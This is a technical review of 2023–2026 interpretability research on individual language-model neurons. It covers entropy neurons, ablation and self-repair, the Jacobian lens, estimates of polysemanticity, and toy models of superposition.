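Neuron 2123, one of the six entropy neurons, is also central to a later study, Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026). Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and looked for patterns in the activations of its last MLP block. Seven neurons, which Balogh calls "consensus" neurons, are active on most tokens. Neuron 2123 is active only 0.5% of the time when all seven are active, but 94.7% of the time when none of them is.

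Balogh then removed the output of the entire block and compared the predictions with those of the intact model:

| Consensus neurons active | Share of positions | Perplexity with the block | Perplexity without it | KL divergence | Factor by which the block changes the correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 0.414 | 1.15 |
| Four | 10.6% | 19.5 | 23.3 | 0.238 | 0.97 |
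| All seven | 25.9% | 39.5 | 43.5 | 0.212 | 0.85 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. It is about 0.02 for the normalisation example above, so 0.414 is a large change. Yet even at these positions, which are only 2.3% of the total, the correct token became just 1.15 times as likely on average. The block's main effect there is to move probability among other tokens.

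Where all seven consensus neurons are active, the block makes the correct token less likely on average, and Balogh describes its output there as noise. This seems too harsh, because removing the block still raises perplexity by 10% at those positions. Both results can hold if the block slightly lowers the probability of correct tokens that were nearly certain and raises the probability of correct tokens that had almost none. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 without the block, and 0.8 and 0.05 with it. The average falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity also falls, from 10.5 to 5. One would expect a layer with entropy neurons to give up some confidence in this way to make its worst misses less severe.

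Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, regardless of which consensus neurons were active. Forcing it on at positions where it is normally off had no measurable effect either. Balogh concludes that the neuron indicates what the block is doing but does not cause it.

This is compatible with Stolfo and colleagues' finding that the same neuron affects the model's predictions. They averaged the absolute size of the change at each token, so improvements and deteriorations both counted, whereas in perplexity they offset each other. A neuron that lowers confidence helps at some positions and hurts at others, so it can change many predictions without changing perplexity.

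*Darkness Visible*, Balogh's follow-up on the same layer, gives an example of such offsetting. Neuron 2123 and four others are usually active together, and when they are, they account for 54% of the length of the block's output. Zeroing all five raised perplexity by only 0.2%, which averages a 2.4% rise at positions with few active consensus neurons and a 0.4% fall at positions with many.

Based on their output vectors, Balogh interprets these five neurons as a "vocabulary reset" towards words such as "the", "in" and "and". But three of the five are among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified, and the output vectors of those three lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding barely uses, so their top tokens depend on a small remainder of each vector. Normalisation explains a very long output with very little effect on perplexity more easily than a vocabulary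 reset does.

Balogh's two papers give inconsistent figures for how often neuron 2123 is active. The first reports activations above 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and above 1.0 on 6.2%. The second reports activations above 1.0 on 11.3%. It is unclear whether larger models have a similar structure. Balogh looked for it in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large and did not find it, but those models have 24 and 36 layers, so layer 11 is far from the end. *Darkness Visible* predicts that the structure would appear in their last layers.

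### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate the effect of a component in an earlier layer. Removing the component changes the input to later layers, whose components may make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose neuron A adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", and neuron B, a few layers later, adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing. Zeroing A then lowers the logit by 1 rather than 3.

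Normalisation can partly compensate for a removed neuron, even if the model has no dedicated backup. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 2, half of it from one neuron, and removing that neuron reduces the length of the residual stream from 10 to 8. Normalisation now divides by a smaller number, so the other half of the logit grows from 1 to 1.25. The ablation therefore lowers the logit by only 0.75, although the neuron contributed 1.

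A small effect in an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. It shows that the model can work without the neuron, which matters when deciding whether to delete it, but not how much the neuron contributes when present. Measuring that contribution requires holding the later components at their original values, as in the measurement of the direct effect. Self-repair also makes it harder to switch off a behaviour by zeroing a neuron, since the remaining components may still produce the behaviour.

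Ablating several neurons together can reveal contributions that single ablations hide. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh zeroed three groups of neurons in the last MLP block. Zeroing each group separately changed perplexity by +0.2%, +1.3% and −0.3%, which adds up to 1.2%, but zeroing all 20 neurons at once raised it by 2.1%. No later block could have compensated, so the gap has to come from the normalisation and the softmax. The margins of error are wide, so the true gap may be smaller.

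Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's role. If a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the neuron's usual function. This is a reason to replace the activation with its average instead, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

### The Jacobian lens

Token scores and the logit lens both skip the later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for Anthropic's Claude models. This lens replaces the later layers with an estimate of their average effect.

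To construct it, one takes the stream after some layer and asks how a tiny change at one token position would alter the final stream, both at that position and at all later ones. For a small enough change, the response is proportional to it, and a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, describes it completely. In Qwen3-8B, this matrix would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The slopes depend on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This leaves one matrix, J, for each layer:

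Jacobian lens at a layer = unembedding × normalise(J × stream after that layer)

The only difference from the logit lens is J. If the later layers did nothing, J would just rescale the stream, the normalisation would undo the rescaling, and the two lenses would give the same result.

The same matrix can be applied to a single neuron. Multiplying the neuron's output vector by J before comparing it with the unembedding columns gives token scores that include indirect effects, averaged over contexts. The early neuron in the first example had a score of zero for "the", but its score with the Jacobian lens would be positive if the later neuron that responds to it were active in enough of the 1,000 prompts. If the later neuron were active in only a tenth of the prompts, the score would be a tenth of what it would be if the neuron were active in all of them. If the early neuron's output caused later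 layers to promote "the" in half of all contexts and suppress it equally in the other half, the score would again be zero, however large the effect was in each context.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the website Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. "Spiders" is a useful intermediate step towards "eight" but a poor continuation of the prompt, so a lens that is meant to show only the next token would not be expected to rank it highly.

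A readable word could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another inside the model. *J-Space* reports that replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the number of legs in its answer from 8 to 6. In a larger set of 192 trials, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. The representations therefore influence the answer, but swapping them does not reliably control it.

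The lens also leaves a lot out. It is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that have their own token. In the layers where it works best, the directions active at any one time explain no more than about 10% of the variation in the stream beyond what random directions would. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so whatever kept the text in Spanish did not depend on the direction the lens had found.

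Anthropic also asked for a public review of the paper. The reviewer found the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing, particularly the swaps, but considered the lens a rough approximation that would miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. For example, a model that writes every digit as a separate token may well have a direction for twenty-two that no single token matches. The reviewer thought such errors would matter more when someone uses a lens direction to change the model than when they only read from it, and recommended the lens for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. The reviewer also attributed most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions. Versions restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so correcting for the later layers may matter less than the lens's name suggests.

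The Jacobian describes only the effects of tiny changes, and a larger change can move later neurons into a different part of their activation function. This is one reason gradient-based scores can fail to predict what steering a neuron will do.

### Whether a direction keeps its meaning between layers

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The logit lens's poor performance in early layers had seemed to suggest that directions in the residual stream change meaning from layer to layer, in which case a neuron's output vector would need a new interpretation for each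 layer above it.

This is plausible because vectors from lower layers remain in the stream. If a direction's meaning changed between layers 5 and 20, the blocks in layer 20 would respond incorrectly to the vectors remaining from lower layers. Training should therefore favour a shared set of directions, at least for information that many layers use.

The finding is also compatible with the failures of the logit lens, because most layers can share directions with one another without sharing them with the unembedding matrix, which only has to fit the final residual stream. The Jacobian lens results also suggest this, since the upcoming token replaces intermediate concepts such as "spiders" in the last few layers.

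This helps anyone studying single neurons, because one description of an output vector can serve for most of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) accordingly treat a neuron as "a context-gated steering vector" in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. But the effect of a vector can still depend on where it is added, even if its meaning stays the same. In Qwen3-8B, only six later layers can act on a vector added in layer 30, compared with 31 for one added in layer 5. If the norm of the residual stream has grown between those layers, the same vector also makes up a smaller share of the normalised stream when added in the later one.

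## How often one neuron serves several unrelated concepts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to, or contributes, several unrelated features. In the best-known case, a single neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

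In 2023, neurons that serve several unrelated concepts seemed to be the norm. In late 2026, several researchers argued that they are rare, estimating their share at a few percent or less. These views differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

### The "John" neuron

Whether a neuron serves several unrelated concepts can depend almost entirely on how "concept" is defined. In an example from Shone and Dunlap, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

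This neuron is polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, since password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated, but its contribution is the same in both contexts. An automated description of when the neuron is active, the kind much earlier work relied on, did not include the name "John".

Conversely, a neuron can activate on text with one obvious theme and still have an unclear function. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be helping the model to capitalise the next word or to keep count of sentences, and its activations alone don't show which.

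The sign of the activation also matters. The gate of the "John" neuron is open (its gate sum is positive) only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector from the stream. Its positive activations are small because the gate is nearly closed when they occur. Someone who collected its highest activations and the top tokens of its output vector would therefore be studying the weak positive side of the neuron instead of the strong negative side. Other neurons can have strong activations of both signs, each with a different function. One can count such a neuron as one unit with two functions or as two units with one function each.

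Studies also differ in whether they include weak activations, and the weaker the activations they include, the more topics each neuron seems to have. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him.

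Whether a neuron serves several unrelated concepts depends partly on what counts as one concept. "John" is arguably a string of letters that two unrelated subjects happen to share. Two inputs can also look unrelated because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. In the comments on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, one reader imagines a neuron that tracks entropy, the physical quantity, and an observer who has never heard of it. The observer sees the neuron become more active when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix, and decides that it "must be polysemantic".

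*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines polysemanticity as large, positive activations on multiple unrelated concepts. This settles three of the choices, since the definition is based on inputs and counts only strong, positive activations. By this definition, the "John" neuron's activations on passwords and Gospels wouldn't count, because they are negative. The post also distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for it.

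### The 2023 ratings

OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, based on text that activated the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Cammarata, who started the project at OpenAI, now says it found about 1.7% of the neurons (roughly 5,200) interpretable by its most generous measure.

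The other 98% were not necessarily polysemantic. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron might stand for a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Or GPT-4 might have explained the neuron badly. Its explanations were worse than those of humans, and the scores improved when it had to come up with counterexamples and revise its explanation to fit them.

A high explanation score was not good evidence that a neuron stood for a single concept either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words or phrases that each explanation covered, and the neurons were active on 64% of these sentences. They then searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neurons, and only half of what they found fitted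 the explanations. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These errors could go unnoticed because OpenAI scored each explanation on only ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is incorrectly explained as responding to "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake lowers the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.05%, and the incorrect explanation nearly always gets a perfect score. In Huang and colleagues' sample, OpenAI's scores were slightly negatively correlated (−0.1) with how well the explanations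 did on Huang and colleagues' own test.

However, the test counted any activation above zero, so a neuron that activated strongly on weekdays and barely on "Philadelphia" would fail as badly as one that responded equally to both. The result is clear evidence that the explanations were incomplete, but weaker evidence that the neurons had several important uses.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. For a neuron that supposedly stands for years, they suggest prompts of the form "The year after Y is". If the neuron stands for years, patching in its activation from a run on another year should change the answer to match that other year. Across their tests, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. This test is demanding because a neuron that is only one of many contributors to the answer would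 also fail it.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately looked at weak activations. They criticized earlier work, including their own, for mostly examining the texts that activated neurons most strongly. Many neurons seem to have one meaning in those texts but also respond weakly to unrelated concepts.

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The researchers divided the range between zero and each neuron's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from every interval. They did the same for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same neurons' activations. One researcher then rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features, without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The ratings reflected how specific an explanation was, how well the activations fitted it, and whether the promoted tokens made sense. The median neuron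 scored 0 out of 14, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median interval for the autoencoder features scored 12.

In another of their tests, a language model received an explanation of when a neuron or autoencoder feature is active and had to judge whether a given token was among those it promotes most. The model was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for autoencoder features; guessing would give 50%. The low score for neurons shows that a description of a neuron's inputs is a poor guide to its contributions, but those contributions could still be coherent rather than mixed. The "John" neuron, for example, would probably also do badly, because its description leaves out the name it promotes.

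It is also unclear how well findings from the one-layer model apply to larger ones. It had only 512 neurons to learn from 100 billion tokens of varied text. Qwen3-8B has 864 times as many neurons, and its later layers can use what earlier ones computed.

### The estimate for Qwen3-32B

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, and has come to think that the field gave up on neurons too early. The essay counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and calls each of them a pole. In what Cammarata describes as preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, the results were:

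| Neuron poles | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

If a neuron uses both poles for unrelated jobs, it serves two unrelated concepts, even if each pole is clean. With 90% of poles clean, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have two clean poles if the poles were independent of each other, and in principle all of these neurons could have two unrelated jobs. The 90% figure is therefore compatible with most neurons being polysemantic in the ordinary sense.

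A neuron's positive and negative poles are worth counting separately because its activation has only one sign at any given position. The neuron therefore never contributes the positive and negative concepts together, and the sign shows which one is active. The sign doesn't help separate unrelated concepts that share a pole.

The estimate also depends on what counts as "related". Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, even though each step in its development makes sense.

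Cammarata mainly distinguishes between neurons whose uses grew out of one another and neurons whose uses are an arbitrary mixture. Researchers can hope to understand why related uses are together, but they would learn nothing from an arbitrary mixture. In a few small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations. But even when each use grew sensibly out of an earlier one, the last can be very different from the first. Someone who understood how this neuron came to respond to "iy" and used it to promote "do it yourself" would still find it active on other words that contain those letters.

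Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers because they change with the layer, the cutoff for weak activations, and decisions such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one concept or two. The essay includes them because early readers felt lost without a rough figure. Tools can overcount a neuron's uses as well as undercount them. One tool reported unrelated uses for the Titanic neuron because it considered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

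The claim still needs an independent test. In late November 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study of the 90% figure, with results to follow.

### Grouping a neuron's uses by circuit

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make judging whether a neuron has "one job" less dependent on a reader's impression. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is the companion to Cammarata's essay and studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it in a given context and which later parts of the model used its output. They then grouped contexts with similar circuits into what they call modes.

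So two texts on different subjects can belong to one mode if the model processes them the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect, and the rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare "tornado" mode.

Researchers still need judgement to count a neuron's modes from its circuit. For the "John" neuron, different earlier neurons presumably detect password tools and Gospels, while the later layers receive the same vector in both cases. A researcher could count two modes by giving more weight to the earlier half of the circuit, or one by giving more weight to the later half.

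The results apply mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This justifies setting weak activations aside for reasons beyond convenience, and it directly challenges the 2023 ratings, which gave every interval of the range equal weight. If weak activations do little, a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts only when weakly active may in practice serve just one. An average over all text could still hide cases where weak activations matter.

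Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions capture what neurons do. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and describe the results, then used these descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, another model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was 95% accurate in telling passages that activated the neuron from random text. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are precise. As Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023, random text rarely contains near misses, so even a vague description can do well. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, for example, the description "US states" would seldom lead to a wrong prediction, because few random passages mention any state.

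Accuracy against random text is also a poor guide to how often an alarm based on the description would be right. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

The second test is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had estimated token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair. For example, if the best replacement would repair 80% of the total damage, the description repaired about 58%. So the descriptions capture most of what strong activations do for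 the model's predictions, but miss a substantial part.

In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that activates the neurons, not just something that happened to be in the examples. But the test can't rule out that other things activate them too. If a description covered only a neuron's response to Colorado, the model could still write a passage about Colorado that activated it more strongly than anything in the collection, and the test wouldn't reveal that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

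In a model with experts, a router sends each token to particular experts, so a neuron receives only a preselected part of the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router had sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted.

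This may not apply to Goodfire's results. inneratom-ai hadn't run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Cammarata also found that models with and without experts were roughly similar, and Qwen3-32B has no experts. Still, neurons behind a router can have narrower roles partly because they process less varied text.

### Two concepts at once

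In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This is the lowest estimate, and it has the narrowest scope.

Only neurons whose output vector combines unrelated concepts in one of its two directions count as polysemantic here. This excludes the "John" neuron, which contributes "John" in both contexts. It also excludes a neuron that contributes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because the neuron never contributes both at once. The figure is a share of cases, so it doesn't measure what share of neurons ever contribute two unrelated concepts.

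This seems to conflict with ROTATE, which split individual neurons' weights into dozens of vocabulary channels. A neuron adds all its output channels whenever it is active. Both results can hold if most of these channels are variations on one theme, or if a few are much stronger than the rest, but not if a typical neuron has several strong channels on unrelated subjects. Applying both methods to the same neurons would show which is the case.

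The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret the neurons' output. The lens could miss a second concept that has no token of its own, making neurons seem to serve fewer concepts than they do. It can also produce spurious tokens, which someone might mistake for a second concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average the lens relies on. Their revised version sorts activations into clusters, estimates the slopes separately for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, the revised lens was more reliable at finding the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

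Even if the figure is exactly right, neurons can still be poor detectors. An alarm for password cracking based on the "John" neuron would also go off for Bible study. But being active in both contexts doesn't make the neuron any worse at promoting the token "John".

### Neurons with several strong uses

*NeuronScope* (2026) still finds neurons with several distinct uses, even among their strong activations. It uses several cooperating AI agents to look for separate patterns in the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. In three open-weight models, the resulting explanations matched the neurons' activations better than explanations written in a single pass. This would be expected if many neurons had several strong uses that a single pass tended to blur together, but it doesn't show how common such neurons are. A more careful method might also improve the explanations of neurons with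 only one use.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons most strongly associated with a particular concept, which are the ones most likely to be dedicated to it. They found that even these neurons consistently responded to other concepts, both in decoder models, which generate text, and in encoder models, which only process it.

However, each concept's activations usually occupied a separate part of the neuron's range, often forming a bell-shaped distribution that overlapped little with the others. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on texts about sport and 5 on texts about politics, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A cutoff at 3.5 would then put about 99.9% of activations on the correct side. This neuron is polysemantic, but a researcher who knows the two ranges can nearly always tell from its activation which concept is present.

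Haider and colleagues used this to intervene more precisely. They changed a neuron's activation only when it was in the range for the target concept, instead of masking the neuron completely. This still changed how the model handled that concept, but did much less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance.

But the model may not use this difference, even if a researcher can. The neuron has only one output vector, so an activation of 5 directly promotes the same tokens as an activation of 2, only more strongly. Later neurons could respond differently to the longer vector because their activation functions are nonlinear. If they don't, the neuron, like the "John" neuron, makes the same kind of contribution for both kinds of input.

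These results are also relevant to whether weak activations are just looser versions of strong ones. In Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds more weakly to related material, such as steam engines. Haider and colleagues' distributions would fit that account if the concepts at different activation levels were related, and would count against it if they were as unrelated as sport and politics in the example above.

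### How the choice of text affects the result

A neuron can look polysemantic only if the sample includes at least two of its uses. If 1% of a neuron's strong activations belong to an unrelated second use, a researcher who reads 25 randomly chosen strong activations has a 78% chance of missing it. With 300, the chance falls to 5%. If the second use occurs only in a kind of text that the dataset doesn't contain, reading more examples from it won't help. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

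testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this as an objection to both Goodfire publications. The purpose of looking inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so what matters is how well descriptions of neurons hold up there, and ordinary text is a poor test of this. The post suggests trying several unusual kinds of text:

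- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- tokens or phrases known to produce strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that received special emphasis in training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

It also proposes a simple minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

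The post reports no experiments, so its objection doesn't show that neurons are mixed on such texts. But OpenAI had already raised a similar concern in 2023 that even its own high-scoring explanations could fail on text unlike the examples, because they describe a correlation between text and activations. Tigges and colleagues' work on circuits should be less vulnerable to this because they examine what activates a neuron and what uses its output, but they can only trace circuits for texts they run through the model.

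### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same data. People agree on what the "John" neuron does in the two prompts but not on whether to call it one concept. The same is true of a neuron with a different function for each sign, or one that has grown from "iy" to "do it yourself". The right choice depends on the purpose, since reading a topic off a neuron requires counting its inputs, while using it to promote something requires counting its contributions.

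The 2026 studies give different impressions of whether a typical neuron in current models has several unrelated strong uses for a single sign of its activation. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues think few neurons do, while *NeuronScope* describes many neurons as responding to distinct patterns. To check this, raters who didn't know what either side expected could examine the same random sample of neurons, using the same texts and the same cutoff for strong activations. They would still have to decide which concepts are related, but they would do so in the same way for every neuron.

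The estimates have changed a lot since 2023, and Cammarata credits changes in both the models and the methods. OpenAI's early results partly support both causes, because its scores rose when it used a more capable model to write the neuron explanations and when it trained the models under study with different activation functions. Running the 2026 methods on GPT-2 XL could help explain why the estimates changed, since explanations and scores for all 307,200 of its neurons are already public. If the newer methods found clear functions for most of those neurons, many were probably never as mixed as they seemed. If the methods failed on GPT-2 XL but worked on Qwen3-32B, the difference would have to lie in the models.

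## Superposition: the argument that networks must share neurons

By 2023, researchers already had an explanation for neurons with unrelated uses. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them vectors that overlap slightly. If this is right, sharing neurons lowers a network's prediction error, so training will keep producing shared neurons, and better labels will never yield one neuron per concept. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had accepted this explanation because they had misread examples.

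### The premises

The standard version of the argument comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One can set it out as four premises:

1. A network could predict better if it represented more features than it has dimensions.
2. Most of these features are rarely active.
3. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions.
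4. The errors caused by a slight overlap cost less than leaving a feature out.

The conclusion is that features share neurons.

Useful features are plausibly both numerous and rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. An MLP block in Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, far fewer than the number of people, places and products there are to know about.

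The claim about nearly perpendicular vectors is a mathematical result. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 vectors that are all exactly perpendicular. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way. If one allows any cosine up to some fixed limit ε, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n. A standard proof picks directions at random and shows that at least e^(nε²/4) of them can fit without any pair overlapping by more than ε. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives:

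| Largest overlap allowed (ε) | Number of vectors guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.1 | About 28,000 |
| 0.2 | About 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The first guarantee is useless, since 4,096 exactly perpendicular vectors also meet that limit. So "exponentially many" depends on holding the limit fixed while the number of dimensions grows, and on how much overlap the network can tolerate.

The limit also applies only to pairs, and overlaps add up when many features are active. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. With 100 other features active at equal strength, the total interference is typically about 16% of the strength of the feature being read (√100 ÷ 64). With 4,096 others active, it is about as large as the feature itself. The argument therefore depends on each feature being active only rarely.

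The argument also assumes that a feature is a direction, and that the distance along it shows how strongly the feature is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths. If a direction's effect can change this much with length, counting directions is not the same as counting features. But Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the experiment doesn't show that models normally store information this way. Hewitt also accepts that methods based on directions often work well.

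### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, with vectors of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To represent several active features, the network adds their vectors. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's vector and sets negative results to zero, as ReLU does. Any two of the three vectors have a dot product of −0.5, which gives:

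| Active features | Dot products with A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read exactly. Two at once are each read at half strength, and three at once cancel out completely.

Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features coincide. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and always guess C's average value. If the features are independent and always have strength 1 when active, one can compare the average squared error, summed over all three:

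| Chance that each feature is active | Chance of two or more at once | Error if all three share | Error if C is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

At 1%, sharing makes the error about 65 times smaller. At 30% it hardly helps, and at 50% it more than doubles the error.

If each coordinate is a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative, as in a gated MLP, then the second neuron responds to B and C with opposite signs (0.87 and −0.87), and the first responds to all three features. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though the network can recover each feature perfectly when it occurs alone. Cammarata's method counts each sign of a neuron as a separate pole. By that count, three of the four poles are clean, because only the negative side of the first neuron mixes two features. A high share of clean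 poles is therefore compatible with superposition, at least in a case this small.

### The toy-model experiments

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements without help. They built tiny networks whose input was a list of numbers, each standing for one feature. A number was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list x into a shorter list h and then reconstruct it:

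h = W × x

reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀ × h + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the vector for one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had designated as important. The researchers had made up the features themselves, so they didn't have to guess what the features were, as they would with a real model.

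In one experiment, the network had only two dimensions for representing five features. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular vectors and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it represented all five, with their vectors arranged in a pentagon.

The ReLU at the end makes this possible. A network without it represented only as many features as it had dimensions, because interference from an extra feature always added more error than representing that feature removed. ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it causes no error when only one feature is active, as in the 120-degree example. Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon overlap positively (a cosine of 0.31), but a slightly negative b can push small positive readings below zero.

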